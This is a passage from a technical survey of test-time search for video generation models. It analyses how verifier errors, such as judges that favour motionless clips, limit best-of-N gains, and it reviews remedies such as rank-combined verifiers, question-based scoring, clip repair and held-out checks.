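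The loss of motion here was by design because the selector penalized motion directly. The researchers chose this combination after seeing the results for the individual sources, so they present it as a description of the data, not as a confirmed finding. It is still a measured example of selection trading motion for other qualities. Even by the overall average, the selector did worse than always using the best source, which scored 0.413.

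### Judges that rate damped motion higher

While checking the rough drafts in CachedSearch, Saini and colleagues found that ImageReward and VideoScore favor reduced motion. Each draft shows nearly the same scene as the full-quality clip from the same seed, but with 3.1% less average optical flow at the default setting and 8.0% less at the most aggressive one. Both verifiers preferred the drafts to the full-quality clips.

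ImageReward may favor clips with less motion because their individual frames are less blurry. It is more surprising that VideoScore also favors them, because motion is one of the aspects it rates. But its human raters tended to score clips with more motion lower on other aspects, so it could have learned to associate less motion with better quality.

The comparison doesn't show that motion alone caused the preference. Skipping network calls may also change textures, colours or small details, and a judge might respond to those. A cleaner experiment would change only the amount of motion, but slowing down a finished clip also changes its timing and usually requires new frames, which introduce faults.

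At the default setting, ImageReward can't have favored drafts very strongly in the 50-prompt test. The best of eight drafts scored 0.749 above the average full-quality clip, and the best full-quality clip scored 0.752 above it. If ImageReward had added a sizeable bonus to every draft's score, the best draft should have scored clearly higher than the best full-quality clip.

No search chose between the two copies in each pair, so the result shows only a preference that a search could exploit. In CachedSearch, all candidates are drafts made with the same caching setting, so a bonus they all share does not affect their ranking. The preference would matter more if a pool contained clips made with different amounts of caching, because the search could then favour the most heavily damped ones. The preference could also mislead a developer who uses a judge's scores to decide how many calls to skip.

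Ordinary candidates come from different seeds and differ in layout, lighting and action as well as motion. Of two matched copies, a judge may rate the one with less motion higher, yet rate a running dog above a motionless one because the running dog fits the prompt better. The direct test of exploitation is to compare the motion of the chosen clips with that of random picks from the same pool.

Published search results often lack that comparison. The "dynamic" score that He and colleagues report for EvoSearch covers changes in attributes rather than movement. The small shifts in dynamic degree that Park and colleagues measured could be due to chance.

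The final full-quality run in CachedSearch restores the movement that caching removed from the winning clip, but it can't restore movement lost because the search chose a seed that produces less motion.

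## How much real quality a larger search budget recovers

Verifiers make many kinds of errors, and a preference for still clips is one of them. The normal model of best-of-N summarizes these errors in one number, the correlation between a verifier's scores and real quality among clips made for the same prompt. A short derivation shows why the fraction of the available gain that a search keeps is equal to that correlation.

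### The correlation law

Let S be a clip's verifier score and Q its real quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average for its prompt. If the two are jointly normal (Gaussian) with correlation ρ, then

Q = ρ·S + √(1 − ρ²)·E

where E is a standard normal variable that doesn't depend on S. It stands for everything about quality that the verifier misses. Best-of-N chooses by S alone, so its choice has no connection with E, and the chosen clip's E averages zero. The chosen clip's S is the highest of N normal draws, which averages e(N). Its expected quality is therefore ρ·e(N). Oracle selection takes the highest Q directly and gets e(N). Dividing one by the other, the search recovers the fraction ρ of the available gain over a random pick, whatever N is.

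Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and the clips for one prompt average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A verifier with ρ = 0.3 would then do as follows:

| Candidates | e(N) | Quality with oracle selection | Quality with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 60.3 | 53.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 67.7 | 55.3 |

Going from 8 candidates to 16 adds 3.4 points under oracle selection but only 1.0 with this verifier, for twice the computing.

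More candidates can make up for a weak verifier, but very inefficiently. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) show that, for large N, a verifier with correlation ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier with N. They warn that this formula greatly overstates the number needed at small budgets, and recommend solving ρ·e(N′) = e(N) for N′ instead, where e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. With ρ = 0.5, matching a perfect verifier's choice from two clips takes about five clips (the formula gives 16), and matching its choice from four takes about 32 (the formula gives 256).

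### Testing the law on two judges

The law holds for any pair of scores, so we can test it by selecting samples with one score and using another to represent real quality. The 467 prompts that Saini and colleagues rescored with VideoScore allow this test. The median rank correlation between ImageReward and VideoScore within a prompt was 0.24. In the normal model, that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.25, so selecting by ImageReward should recover about a quarter of the gain available on VideoScore. It recovered 21.2%, which is close to the prediction.

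The match is less close if the gains are added up across prompts before calculating the share recovered. On VideoScore's scale of 1 to 4, ImageReward's picks fell short of the best clip by 0.230 on average, and random picks by 0.263, so the search recovered only about 13% of the total gain. The 21.2% gives every prompt equal weight, whereas the total depends mostly on prompts whose clips differ widely. Saini and colleagues' version of the law for mixed prompts accounts for this by weighting each prompt's correlation by the spread of its scores. The lower figure would fit if the judges' scores were less correlated on prompts where VideoScore's scores differed widely.

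ImageReward agreed better with VQAScore, which rates how well pictures match a text, with a median rank correlation of 0.55 across 49 prompts. But agreement between two metrics isn't evidence that either is right. If neither measures motion, their scores can agree closely and both be wrong about a motionless dog. VideoScore is also a doubtful substitute for human viewers, because it ranked clips from recent generators no better than chance.

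The normal model predicts a constant share as the number of candidates grows, but with real scores the share sometimes rises and sometimes falls. When Saini and colleagues chose clips from rough drafts, the share of ImageReward's gain that they kept rose from 91.1% with two candidates to 95.7% with sixteen. One reason is that the scores have a ceiling, so the best few clips in a large pool are nearly tied and choosing the wrong one loses little of the gain. However, they calculate that this accounts for less than one percentage point of the rise.

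Reddy M and Karmakar found a larger departure in a program-writing task, where running each program gave its true score. A learned verifier with a correlation of 0.50 chose programs that earned only 32% as much as a perfect verifier's choices from 4,096 candidates. Language models judging code had a correlation of only 0.12 but reached 74% with 32 candidates. These percentages include what a random pick would earn, so the 74% may be high largely because the generator was often right. Predictions improved greatly when Reddy M and Karmakar replaced the ordinary correlation with a rank correlation, which makes sense because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

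### When more candidates lower quality

Since e(N) always rises with N, the law predicts that a larger pool improves quality whenever ρ is positive. A weak verifier only slows the improvement. Quality can fall only if the verifier's errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring clips.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. Let u be a clip's position in the verifier's ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average real quality of clips at that position. The expected quality of the chosen clip is

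V(N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The factor N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's position in the ranking, and it concentrates near the top as N grows. With 4 candidates, the winner comes from the top 5% of the ranking 19% of the time, and with 16 candidates, 56% of the time. V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q(u) falls somewhere as u rises, and where that fall begins determines the search budget at which V(N) starts to decline.

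Return to the running dog, and suppose the verifier works well over most of its range. Real quality climbs steadily from 40 at the bottom of the ranking to 59 at the 95th percentile. The top 5% consists of sharp, nearly motionless dogs with a quality of 30. The formula then gives:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 48.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 47.8 | 42.3 |

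The correlation between ranking position and quality is still about 0.49 in this example, because 95% of the clips are in the right order. A test on random clips would make the verifier look useful, and it is useful with two to four candidates. With 16 candidates, the user would do better taking the first clip the model makes.

Gui and colleagues also worked out which kinds of error produce such a turn, assuming that a score equals real quality plus an independent error and that quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, more candidates keep helping. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, the improvement levels off. With still heavier tails, an extremely high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the result eventually returns to that of a random pick. The result can become worse than a random pick if the errors are normal but vary more for bad clips than for good ones,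 because the highest scores come mostly from bad clips.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the budget at which this happens. If correct answers have a higher average score than wrong ones, but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2·(difference in spreads)²))

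If the averages differ by 1 and the correct answers have a spread of 1, n* is about 7 when the wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, which a video search can reach. When the wrong answers have a spread of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A small change in the verifier can therefore determine whether anyone sees the decline.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about learned judges of text. The judges it examined had light-tailed errors, which can't cause quality to decline if they are independent of it. It therefore attributes the declines in earlier experiments to errors that depend on quality. A preference for still clips is such an error when the prompt asks for movement.

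Gui and colleagues tested real verifiers on language-model answers and found that quality rarely declined among the highest-scoring answers, and only in code generation. They also prove that results from a finite pool of candidates can't rule out a decline in a larger one. A video search that improves steadily up to 16 candidates could therefore still get worse at 64.

### From four candidates to sixteen

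*Sampling headroom is not selection gain* measured the effect of a larger search budget on 192 Physics-IQ scenes, using the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 to generate 16 clips per scene. It compared each selector's choice from the first four clips with its choice from all 16.

One selector uses a cycle score. The program adds noise to a finished latent, has the generator denoise it again over several steps, and measures the distance between the result and the original. A smaller distance is better. The held-out retrieval selector uses real recordings of other kinds of events as a guide to how the scene should look and move. The reference selector, also in the table, uses a second recording of the same event.

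| Clip chosen by | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ score itself (oracle) | 35.09 | 44.32 | +9.23 | 7.44 to 11.14 |
| Second recording of the event | 32.19 | 36.99 | +4.80 | 3.12 to 6.57 |
| Cycle score | 27.53 | 27.79 | +0.26 | −1.59 to 2.10 |
| Held-out retrieval | 29.21 | 28.60 | −0.61 | −2.73 to 1.62 |

A single clip scored 25.07 and took 20 network evaluations. The larger pools contained much better clips, but neither practical selector in the table gained measurably from them. With the cycle score, choosing from four clips took 120 evaluations and gained 2.46 points over a single clip. Choosing from 16 took 480 evaluations and gained another 0.26 points.

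Proprio's score did worse, falling from 25.30 to 24.55, just below the score for a single clip. A verifier based on the larger ABot model rose from 26.59 to 28.23. Neither change has a reported interval, so either could be due to chance.

Some of the 9.23-point gain may not be real quality. The oracle is as circular here as in *Video-T1*, and it also benefits from clips that happen to match one particular recording. Choosing by the second recording, which avoids part of that circularity, gained 4.80 points. That is about half as much, but still far more than the practical selectors gained.

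### Opportunity and alignment

The researchers divide each change into two parts. Let H be the headroom, here the oracle's gain over a single clip, and R the share of it that a selector recovers. The selector's gain is H·R. When the pool grows, both can change, and the published figures fit this identity:

change in gain = (average R)·(change in H) + (average H)·(change in R)

The first term, opportunity, is the gain from having better clips to choose from. The second, alignment, is the gain or loss from recognizing them more or less reliably. For the cycle score, H rose from 10.02 to 19.25 while R fell from 24.6% to 14.1%. Opportunity therefore added 1.78 points, and alignment subtracted 1.52.

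For held-out retrieval, opportunity added 2.75 points and alignment subtracted 3.36. The interval for that loss, −5.43 to −1.24, excludes zero, so this selector became worse at finding the good clips as the pool grew. The cycle score's alignment loss could still be chance, since its interval, −3.36 to 0.51, includes zero.

Under the correlation law, R should stay the same at every width. It roughly did for the ABot verifier, at 15% and 16%. It fell for most of the others, including the least-motion rule, which had the highest score of the practical selectors tested at both widths but dropped from 52% to 35%. These declines suggest that errors matter more near the top of the ranking, as in the example of the motionless dogs. The average quality of the chosen clips stayed about level, so the wider search mainly wasted computing and did no clear harm.

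Across the paper's combinations of generator, verifier and budget, the correlation between score and quality explained 63% of the variation in the recovered share. In a stricter check, the researchers measured the correlation on 27 groups of scenes and used it to predict the share on 39 others, with an average error of 7 percentage points. For a generator left out of the calibration, the average error was about 15 points, as large as some of the shares. Measuring the correlation also requires clips with known quality, so a user can't apply the law to decide which verifier to trust on a new model without some graded examples.

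### Adaptive budgets

If some scenes benefit more from search than others, a program could stop early on most of them and save its candidates for the rest. But returns diminish as N, the number of candidates per scene, grows, so an uneven split lowers total quality unless the scenes that get more candidates improve enough to make up for the loss on the others.

Suppose every scene gets four candidates. With a perfect verifier, the gain is 1.03 standard deviations. If a random half of the scenes get one candidate each and the other half get seven, the average is still four, but the gain drops to (0 + 1.35)/2, or 0.68. An adaptive rule has to make up this difference, which *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* calls the entry fee, before it can beat an even split.

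The researchers tried twelve rules for stopping the search based on the verifier's scores, with up to eight candidates. The table gives the best rule for each generator. The scores come from different tests, so only the percentages can be compared between rows.

| Generator | Entry fee | Share earned back | Best rule minus even split | Oracle stopping minus even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 5B | 0.114 | 69% | −0.035 | +0.099 |
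| Wan2.1 14B | 1.621 | 42% | −0.946 | +2.554 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 2.020 | 49% | −1.035 | +3.340 |

The best rules did better than chance at picking which scenes would benefit from more candidates, but not by enough to offset the rules' overhead. The last column shows that a rule with perfect information would have beaten an even split of the budget on all three generators, but the scores didn't contain enough of that information.

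Another experiment kept the budget at 60 denoising evaluations per clip but used 20 of them to disturb and re-predict uncertain parts of the latent during generation. On 179 hard VideoPhy2 prompts, the share of clips that passed on both physics and prompt adherence fell from 5.0% to 3.4% (nine clips to six). It also fell in three repeats with new seeds. The method showed no benefit, but every interval for the change included zero, so the results don't show that it does harm.

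Adaptive budgets can work elsewhere. In a test on 128 maths problems, a language model scored 2.6 percentage points higher when it sampled more on problems where its first answers disagreed than when it split the budget evenly, though the whole gain came from seven problems.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. The failure of the rules they tested doesn't rule out better ones. Their best selector for four candidates combined low motion with past results. They chose it after comparing seven versions and never ran it with 16 candidates. Their compute figures count network evaluations but not memory or waiting time. The comparison between four and 16 candidates covers only one generator and one benchmark.

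### Why other curves kept rising

Yuan and colleagues got much better results on Physics-IQ with the V-JEPA 2 surprise score. For their unnamed 5-billion-parameter generator, the Physics-IQ score stayed at 27.76 with two candidates, then rose to 31.87 with four, 32.32 with eight and 32.90 with 16. A verifier that tracks the benchmark more closely can therefore recover a useful gain, but four candidates were enough for 80% of it. Going from four to 16 added about one point and raised the generation time on one GPU from 7 minutes to 28.

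The results for Proprio are harder to reconcile. Hassan and colleagues gained 3.0 points with 16 candidates, while *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* found a slight loss on the same benchmark and Wan2.2 model. Three differences in setup could matter. The audit's random baseline was about four points lower. It scored each clip with four network evaluations, while Hassan and colleagues used 16, with four draws at each of four noise levels. Its formula also measures how much disturbing the latent changes the network's output, whereas theirs measures the error against the known correct velocity. The audit may therefore have tested a noisier version of their score.

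*Video-T1*'s VBench curves rose up to 30 candidates before levelling off. This is compatible with the flat Physics-IQ results, partly because *Video-T1* measured the gain starting from a single clip, and the first few candidates supply much of that gain. The cycle score also rose at first, then barely changed between four and 16 candidates.

The other reason is that ρ depends on the measure of quality as well as the verifier. A vision-language model may follow VBench's object scores closely, because a single frame is often enough to judge them. Physics-IQ scores depend on where and when things move, which the same model may judge badly. The gains on PAI-Bench, which rewards consistency and faithfulness to the starting image, are consistent with this. A selector built partly from measures of those two qualities raised Wan2.2's score from 0.7594 to 0.7698 with eight candidates, while VideoReward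 raised it only to 0.7639.

A rising benchmark curve also says less about real quality than it seems to. Suppose a verifier has a correlation of a with a benchmark, and the benchmark has a correlation of b with what viewers want. The verifier's own correlation with what viewers want can then lie anywhere between

a·b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and a·b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 1. The benchmark score would rise with every increase in budget, but the videos might become better or worse for viewers. If both are 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1, and under the normal model a larger search must bring some real improvement. The low end is possible when the verifier and the benchmark share an error that viewers don't make, such as scoring a video too highly because a dog in it stays in place.

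## Methods for making verifiers harder to exploit

A search can exploit any error in the score that ranks its candidates. One remedy is to rank them with several verifiers that make different errors, so a clip that one verifier overrates must also score well on the others.

### Combining verifiers by rank

*Video-T1* combines VisionReward, VideoScore and VideoLLaMA3. Their scales differ, so adding the raw scores would give the most influence to the verifier with the widest range. The program instead sorts the candidates by each verifier's score and gives the lowest clip rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. The combined score of clip i is

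H(i) = (1/M)·Σ cᵥ·Rankᵥ(i), summed over the M verifiers

where cᵥ is the weight of verifier v. The search keeps the clip with the highest H. Here is an invented example with equal weights and the prompt "a dog runs across a beach":

| Clip | Verifier A (0 to 1) | Verifier B (1 to 4) | Verifier C (0 to 100) | Sum of scores | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running dog | 0.80 | 2.9 | 61 | 64.7 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
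| Walking dog | 0.70 | 2.6 | 60 | 63.3 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| Motionless dog | 0.60 | 2.7 | 90 | 93.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |

Summing the scores selects the motionless dog because verifier C greatly overrates it and has the widest scale. With ranks instead of scores, C's 29-point error counts for only one place, so the running dog wins.

Ranking doesn't help when the verifiers share an error. If B also ranks the motionless dog first, the motionless dog and the running dog tie at 2.33. If A then moves the motionless dog up to second place, it wins with 2.67.

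The normal model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each verifier's score is real quality, scaled to a variance of 1, plus an error of variance σ². If the errors of any two verifiers have a correlation of c, averaging K verifiers leaves an error variance of

σ²·(c + (1 − c)/K)

Averaging more verifiers reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each verifier's score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. If their errors are independent, averaging three verifiers raises the correlation to 0.48. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging three raises it to only 0.36, and adding more can't raise it above 0.41. The three verifiers in *Video-T1* are all vision-language models, so they probably share some errors, such as missing a fault that falls between sampled frames.

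Liu and colleagues report that a mixture of verifiers raised total VBench scores more than single verifiers did. They used several because they found that each verifier's accuracy varied across VBench dimensions.

Riise and colleagues ran a more detailed test, though on still images. For each prompt, they picked the best of 195 images using each of three verifiers separately and then using the three verifiers' combined rankings. They graded the selected images on T2I-CompBench++, a held-out benchmark for how well images match detailed prompts.

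| Picture chosen by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic rating | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Rank combination | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

The combination beat the average of its three members in every category, so it is a safer choice for a user who doesn't know which verifier to trust. But ImageReward alone did better on colour, shape and texture, because the combination gave equal weight to an aesthetic rating that didn't help with those tasks. On spatial relations, a vision-language model trained to check prompts scored 0.36, well above the combination, so a single verifier suited to the task can work better than several that aren't.

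### Fitting the weights to ratings

If equal weights give poor verifiers too much influence, a researcher can fit the weights to ratings of real clips. Oshima and colleagues did this for their calibrated reward, the verifier in their beam-search experiments:

r* = Σ wᵢ·rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The rᵢ are the six scores also tested individually, and a vision-language model supplied the ratings. The grid of weights, in steps of 0.25, has about 15,600 combinations. The best combination gives motion more weight when the prompts describe a lot of motion.

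The next example, with invented scores, shows why the motion weight matters.

| Score | Motionless dog | Running dog |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.990 | 0.930 |
| Smoothness | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| Imaging quality | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.240 | 0.270 |
| Motion | 0.450 | 0.640 |
| r* with a motion weight of 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| r* with a motion weight of 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.682 |

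The other five weights are 1. If the motion score uses a natural logarithm, the running dog's clip has about 21 times as much movement as the other clip. It still loses narrowly at a motion weight of 0.5, but wins at the next higher weight on the grid. On a prompt about a sleeping dog, the higher weight could just as easily favour the wrong clip, so a user needs to know how much motion a prompt calls for before choosing the weights.

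On every prompt set, the calibrated reward correlated with Gemini's ratings better than any single score did. It could not have done worse on the clips those ratings came from, because the grid includes each score alone, with the others weighted 0. The later searches are a better test. In them, ratings from Gemini, GPT-4o and VideoScore rose with the reward as the budget grew.

Human raters also preferred the searched clips to unsearched ones. They preferred beam search to best-of-64 too, but this doesn't test the calibration because both searches used the same reward. In the example clips that Oshima and colleagues show, the calibrated choices look more balanced than those made with single scores.

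Fitting the weights in advance also saves time. It takes 64 ratings per prompt, or 16 minutes at 15 seconds each, and the search then needs no more ratings. Querying the vision-language model for every score in a 50-step search with 32 continuations per step would take 1,600 queries, or nearly seven hours.

The method uses Gemini's ratings as the target instead of a single score. Even a reward that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.49 with the human labels in the researchers' own check. In the same check, Gemini gave 8 out of 10 both to a fashion portrait in which the person's arms were missing and to a picnic scene with the wrong number of sandwiches or bottles, while people rated them 1.2 and 1.5 out of 5. Refitting the weights can't correct such errors, and none of the six scores counts arms or sandwiches directly.

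### Asking whether the action happens

A more direct remedy is to check each clip for the action in the prompt. Tyagi, Boinpally and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trial-and-Error*, tested this with Veo 2.0, a Google model that animated a starting image for four seconds. Their program works as follows:

1. A vision-language model turns the prompt and image into up to 20 yes-or-no questions about what the clip should show. It writes up to 20 more about common faults, such as extra limbs, vanishing objects, or things that should move but don't.
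2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the questions for a generated clip, and the program rewrites the prompt to address each "no". It does this ten times and keeps the best prompt.
3. The program generates 10 or 100 clips with that prompt, using earlier scores to choose which seeds and guidance strengths to try next.
4. It discards clips with abrupt cuts, two-second loops or two-second freezes, and keeps the highest-scoring clip that remains.

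The questions form a tree. "Is the dog running?" comes under "Is there a dog?" and counts only if the answer to that question is yes. If aᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score of a question is

Sᵢ = aᵢ·(score of the question above it)

and the clip's score is the average over all the questions. Suppose there are six, asking whether there is a dog, whether there is a beach, whether the dog is on the beach, whether it runs, whether it crosses the beach while running, and whether its legs look right. A sharp, motionless dog passes four and scores 0.67. A dog that runs across the beach with two merged paws passes five and scores 0.83. Even if the judge wrongly said that the motionless dog crossed the beach, the answer wouldn't count, because the dog isn't running.

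Tyagi and colleagues ran the method on 100 tasks and used several scores to pick clips from the same 100-clip searches. UVQ rates general video quality. RAHF is an image model trained on human feedback, and the program takes its lowest score over ten frames. The motion column gives the share of clips that passed VBench's dynamic-degree test. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the chosen clip and the percentage in which they preferred a random one. The rest were ties.

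| Clip chosen by | Clips with clear motion | Subject consistency | People preferred chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, original prompt | 23.0% | 0.967 | – |
| UVQ | 25.5% | 0.961 | 60 / 10 |
| RAHF | 42.9% | 0.948 | 69 / 9 |
| Questions | 44.9% | 0.957 | 63 / 8 |
| Average of the three | 25.5% | 0.963 | 66 / 9 |

Selecting clips by questions nearly doubled the share of moving clips, while selecting by UVQ barely changed it. But RAHF, which scores single frames, did almost as well as the questions, so the increase can't be due entirely to using questions. The percentages are consistent with a total of 98 clips, in which case the questions and RAHF would differ by only two clips. The comparison also lacks the share of moving clips among random picks from the same searches, so some of the increase could come from the new guidance settings. Rewriting the prompt by itself raised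 the share only to 27.0%.

A combined verifier may not favour action even if some of its members do. In the last row, two of the three members picked moving clips more than 40% of the time on their own, but their average with UVQ did so only 25.5% of the time. UVQ's scores may have varied more between candidates after scaling, which would have given them more influence than the other two members' scores despite the equal weights.

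People liked the clips chosen using questions only slightly more often than those chosen using UVQ. Tyagi and colleagues had asked them to judge realism and overall quality, which may not have drawn their attention to a missing action. The dynamic degree metric can't distinguish the requested action from camera drift.

The reliability of the scores depends heavily on the model that answers the questions. In a check of 100 answers, Gemini matched human answers on 92% of the questions about content and 82% of those about faults. It sometimes mistook fast, natural movement for a jump cut, and a search could exploit that error by choosing calmer clips. The number of questions of each type also matters. If a video of a running dog fails four of 20 fault questions and a video of a motionless dog fails only two questions about the action, the video of the motionless dog scores higher.

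Tyagi and colleagues added the freeze filter partly because a static clip can pass many fault questions. The filter catches only extreme cases. About three quarters of the clips UVQ selected passed the filter but failed the motion test.

### Repairing a clip instead of rejecting it

All the methods so far can only choose among the clips that the generator happens to make. If every running dog has merged paws and every clean dog stands still, a better verifier can't supply a clean running dog. Candidate recycling, from He and colleagues (not the group behind EvoSearch), tries to make the missing clip by repairing a weak one. With its default settings, it works as follows:

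1. Generate six complete clips and score them with VideoReward for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt.
2. Discard the two that match the prompt worst.
3. Send the two remaining clips with the worst motion for repair, and keep the other two.
4. Give a vision-language model four frames from each weak clip, its prompt and its score. The model writes a new prompt that stresses what is lacking.
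5. Mix noise back into the weak clip's latent and denoise it again with the new prompt.
6. Return the repaired clips to the pool and repeat the process for visual quality. At the end, keep the clip with the highest total from VideoReward.

The amount of noise depends on the fault. Motion settles early in denoising, so a motion repair goes back to t = 0.6, where the mixing formula leaves 40% of the clean latent. A visual repair goes back only to t = 0.3, which leaves 70%, preserving most of the layout and movement. In one example, a rabbit that should have been walking barely moved before the repair but walked after it, and optical flow with the camera's movement removed confirmed the change.

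The next table compares search methods on the small Wan model, using 110 prompts and five seeds per prompt. Recycling used about 900 network evaluations per clip, and the other methods could use up to 1,000.

| Search | VideoReward, visual | VideoReward, motion | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip | 1.374 | 0.955 | 81.92 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.446 | 1.122 | 82.94 |
| Beam search | 1.441 | 1.083 | 82.24 |
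| EvoSearch | 1.461 | 1.101 | 81.90 |
| Candidate recycling | 1.473 | 1.106 | 83.75 |

Recycling and best-of-10 raised the sum of the two VideoReward scores by similar amounts, 0.25 and 0.24, but on VBench, which the search didn't optimize, recycling gained 1.83 points and best-of-10 gained 1.02. More of recycling's verifier gain therefore carried over to an independent measure. This advantage almost disappeared on the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, where recycling scored 84.25 and best-of-N scored 84.10. On the small models, best-of-N did better when the budget was only 400 evaluations.

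Nearly two thirds of the 1.83 points came from VBench's semantic score. A more detailed prompt could raise that score without any repair, but the main comparisons don't include best-of-N with prompts rewritten by the same model. They also don't test adding noise and denoising again with the prompt unchanged, though Ouasfi and colleagues found that this step alone brought large gains in camera control. Switching to a sampler that adds less excess noise during repairs contributed 0.5 of the 1.83 points.

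Subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness rose. Clips with less motion could produce the same gains, and He and colleagues did not report dynamic degree separately. The method still uses VideoReward to choose which clips to repair and which one to return, so it can return a clip that VideoReward overrates. The repair model receives only four frames, too few to show most motion faults. The researchers add that clips with several entangled faults, or a very poor match to the prompt, are hard to repair.

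Human judgments are stronger evidence that the clips improved. Twenty people made 400 blind comparisons, with the order of the two clips randomised. They preferred the recycled clip in 296, the other clip in 73 and neither in 31. Against best-of-10, the recycled clip won 68 comparisons, tied 14 and lost 18.

### Checking the result with measures the search didn't use

The EvoSearch row shows why a search needs a held-out judge. Both VideoReward scores rose substantially, but the VBench total fell by 0.02 points. If VBench is a fair measure of quality here, this is verifier hacking. Without the last column, EvoSearch would look better than beam search.

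A held-out judge is useful only if its errors differ from the verifier's and it can rank clips from the generator being evaluated. VideoScore cannot rank clips from recent generators. A benchmark's total score can also stay the same or rise when one dimension gets worse, because other dimensions improve, so evaluations should report the separate scores as well.

Evaluations should report the amount of motion separately. In Tyagi and colleagues' results, five of the six VBench scores barely differed between selectors, while the share of moving clips ranged from 25.5% to 44.9%. Mean optical flow, with camera movement subtracted as Yin and colleagues did, would give more information than classifying each clip as moving or not.

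The simplest comparison is to rank the candidates for each prompt by flow, from 1 for the least motion to N for the most, and average the winner's rank over many prompts. If motion has no effect on which candidate wins, the expected average is (N + 1)/2, or 4.5 with eight candidates. Over 100 prompts the standard error is about 0.23, so an average below 4 would be strong evidence that the search is biased towards still videos. Prompts for still scenes need a separate average, because a low rank is not a problem there.

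Blind human comparison is the most direct check, but its design affects what it can detect. He and colleagues collected many judgments on only 20 prompts, so their results may not hold for other prompts. Tyagi and colleagues covered 100 prompts, each judged by one person. In a separate test of 30 pairs, their two annotators agreed on 70%, compared with about 41% expected by chance. To detect a missing action, a study also has to show viewers the prompt and ask whether the clip shows the requested action. If the prompt asks for a running dog, viewers asked only about realism may reasonably prefer a lifelike clip in which the dog never runs.

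### Stopping when a held-out measure stops rising

The remaining remedy is to limit the search, as a finite λ limits sequential Monte Carlo. A developer would add candidates only while a held-out measure keeps improving. The researchers in the experiments above did not test this proposal, since they set their budgets in advance.

One large pool per test prompt is enough to estimate the whole curve. Generate M clips, sort them by the verifier's score, and grade them all with the held-out measure. If a search had drawn only N of them at random, the clip in place j from the top would have won with probability

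C(M − j, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With M = 16 and N = 4, the top clip wins 25% of the time, the second 20% and the third 16%. Weighting the held-out grades by these probabilities gives the expected quality at N = 4, and the same 16 clips provide the estimate for every smaller budget. The developer then picks the smallest N after which the curve no longer clearly rises.

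In the Physics-IQ audit, raising the number of candidates from four to sixteen barely improved results with the cycle score, so stopping at four would have cut computing by three quarters. However, the audit's intervals were several points wide, and a developer with few test prompts could easily mistake random variation for a peak in performance.

The held-out measure also loses some of its independence once developers use it to decide when to stop the search. If they try many budgets, verifiers and weights and keep the combination with the best score, that score will be partly luck. They can remove this bias by choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another, but that doesn't correct errors that the verifier and the held-out measure share. If there are such errors, developers following the stopping rule may enlarge the search even as the videos get worse.
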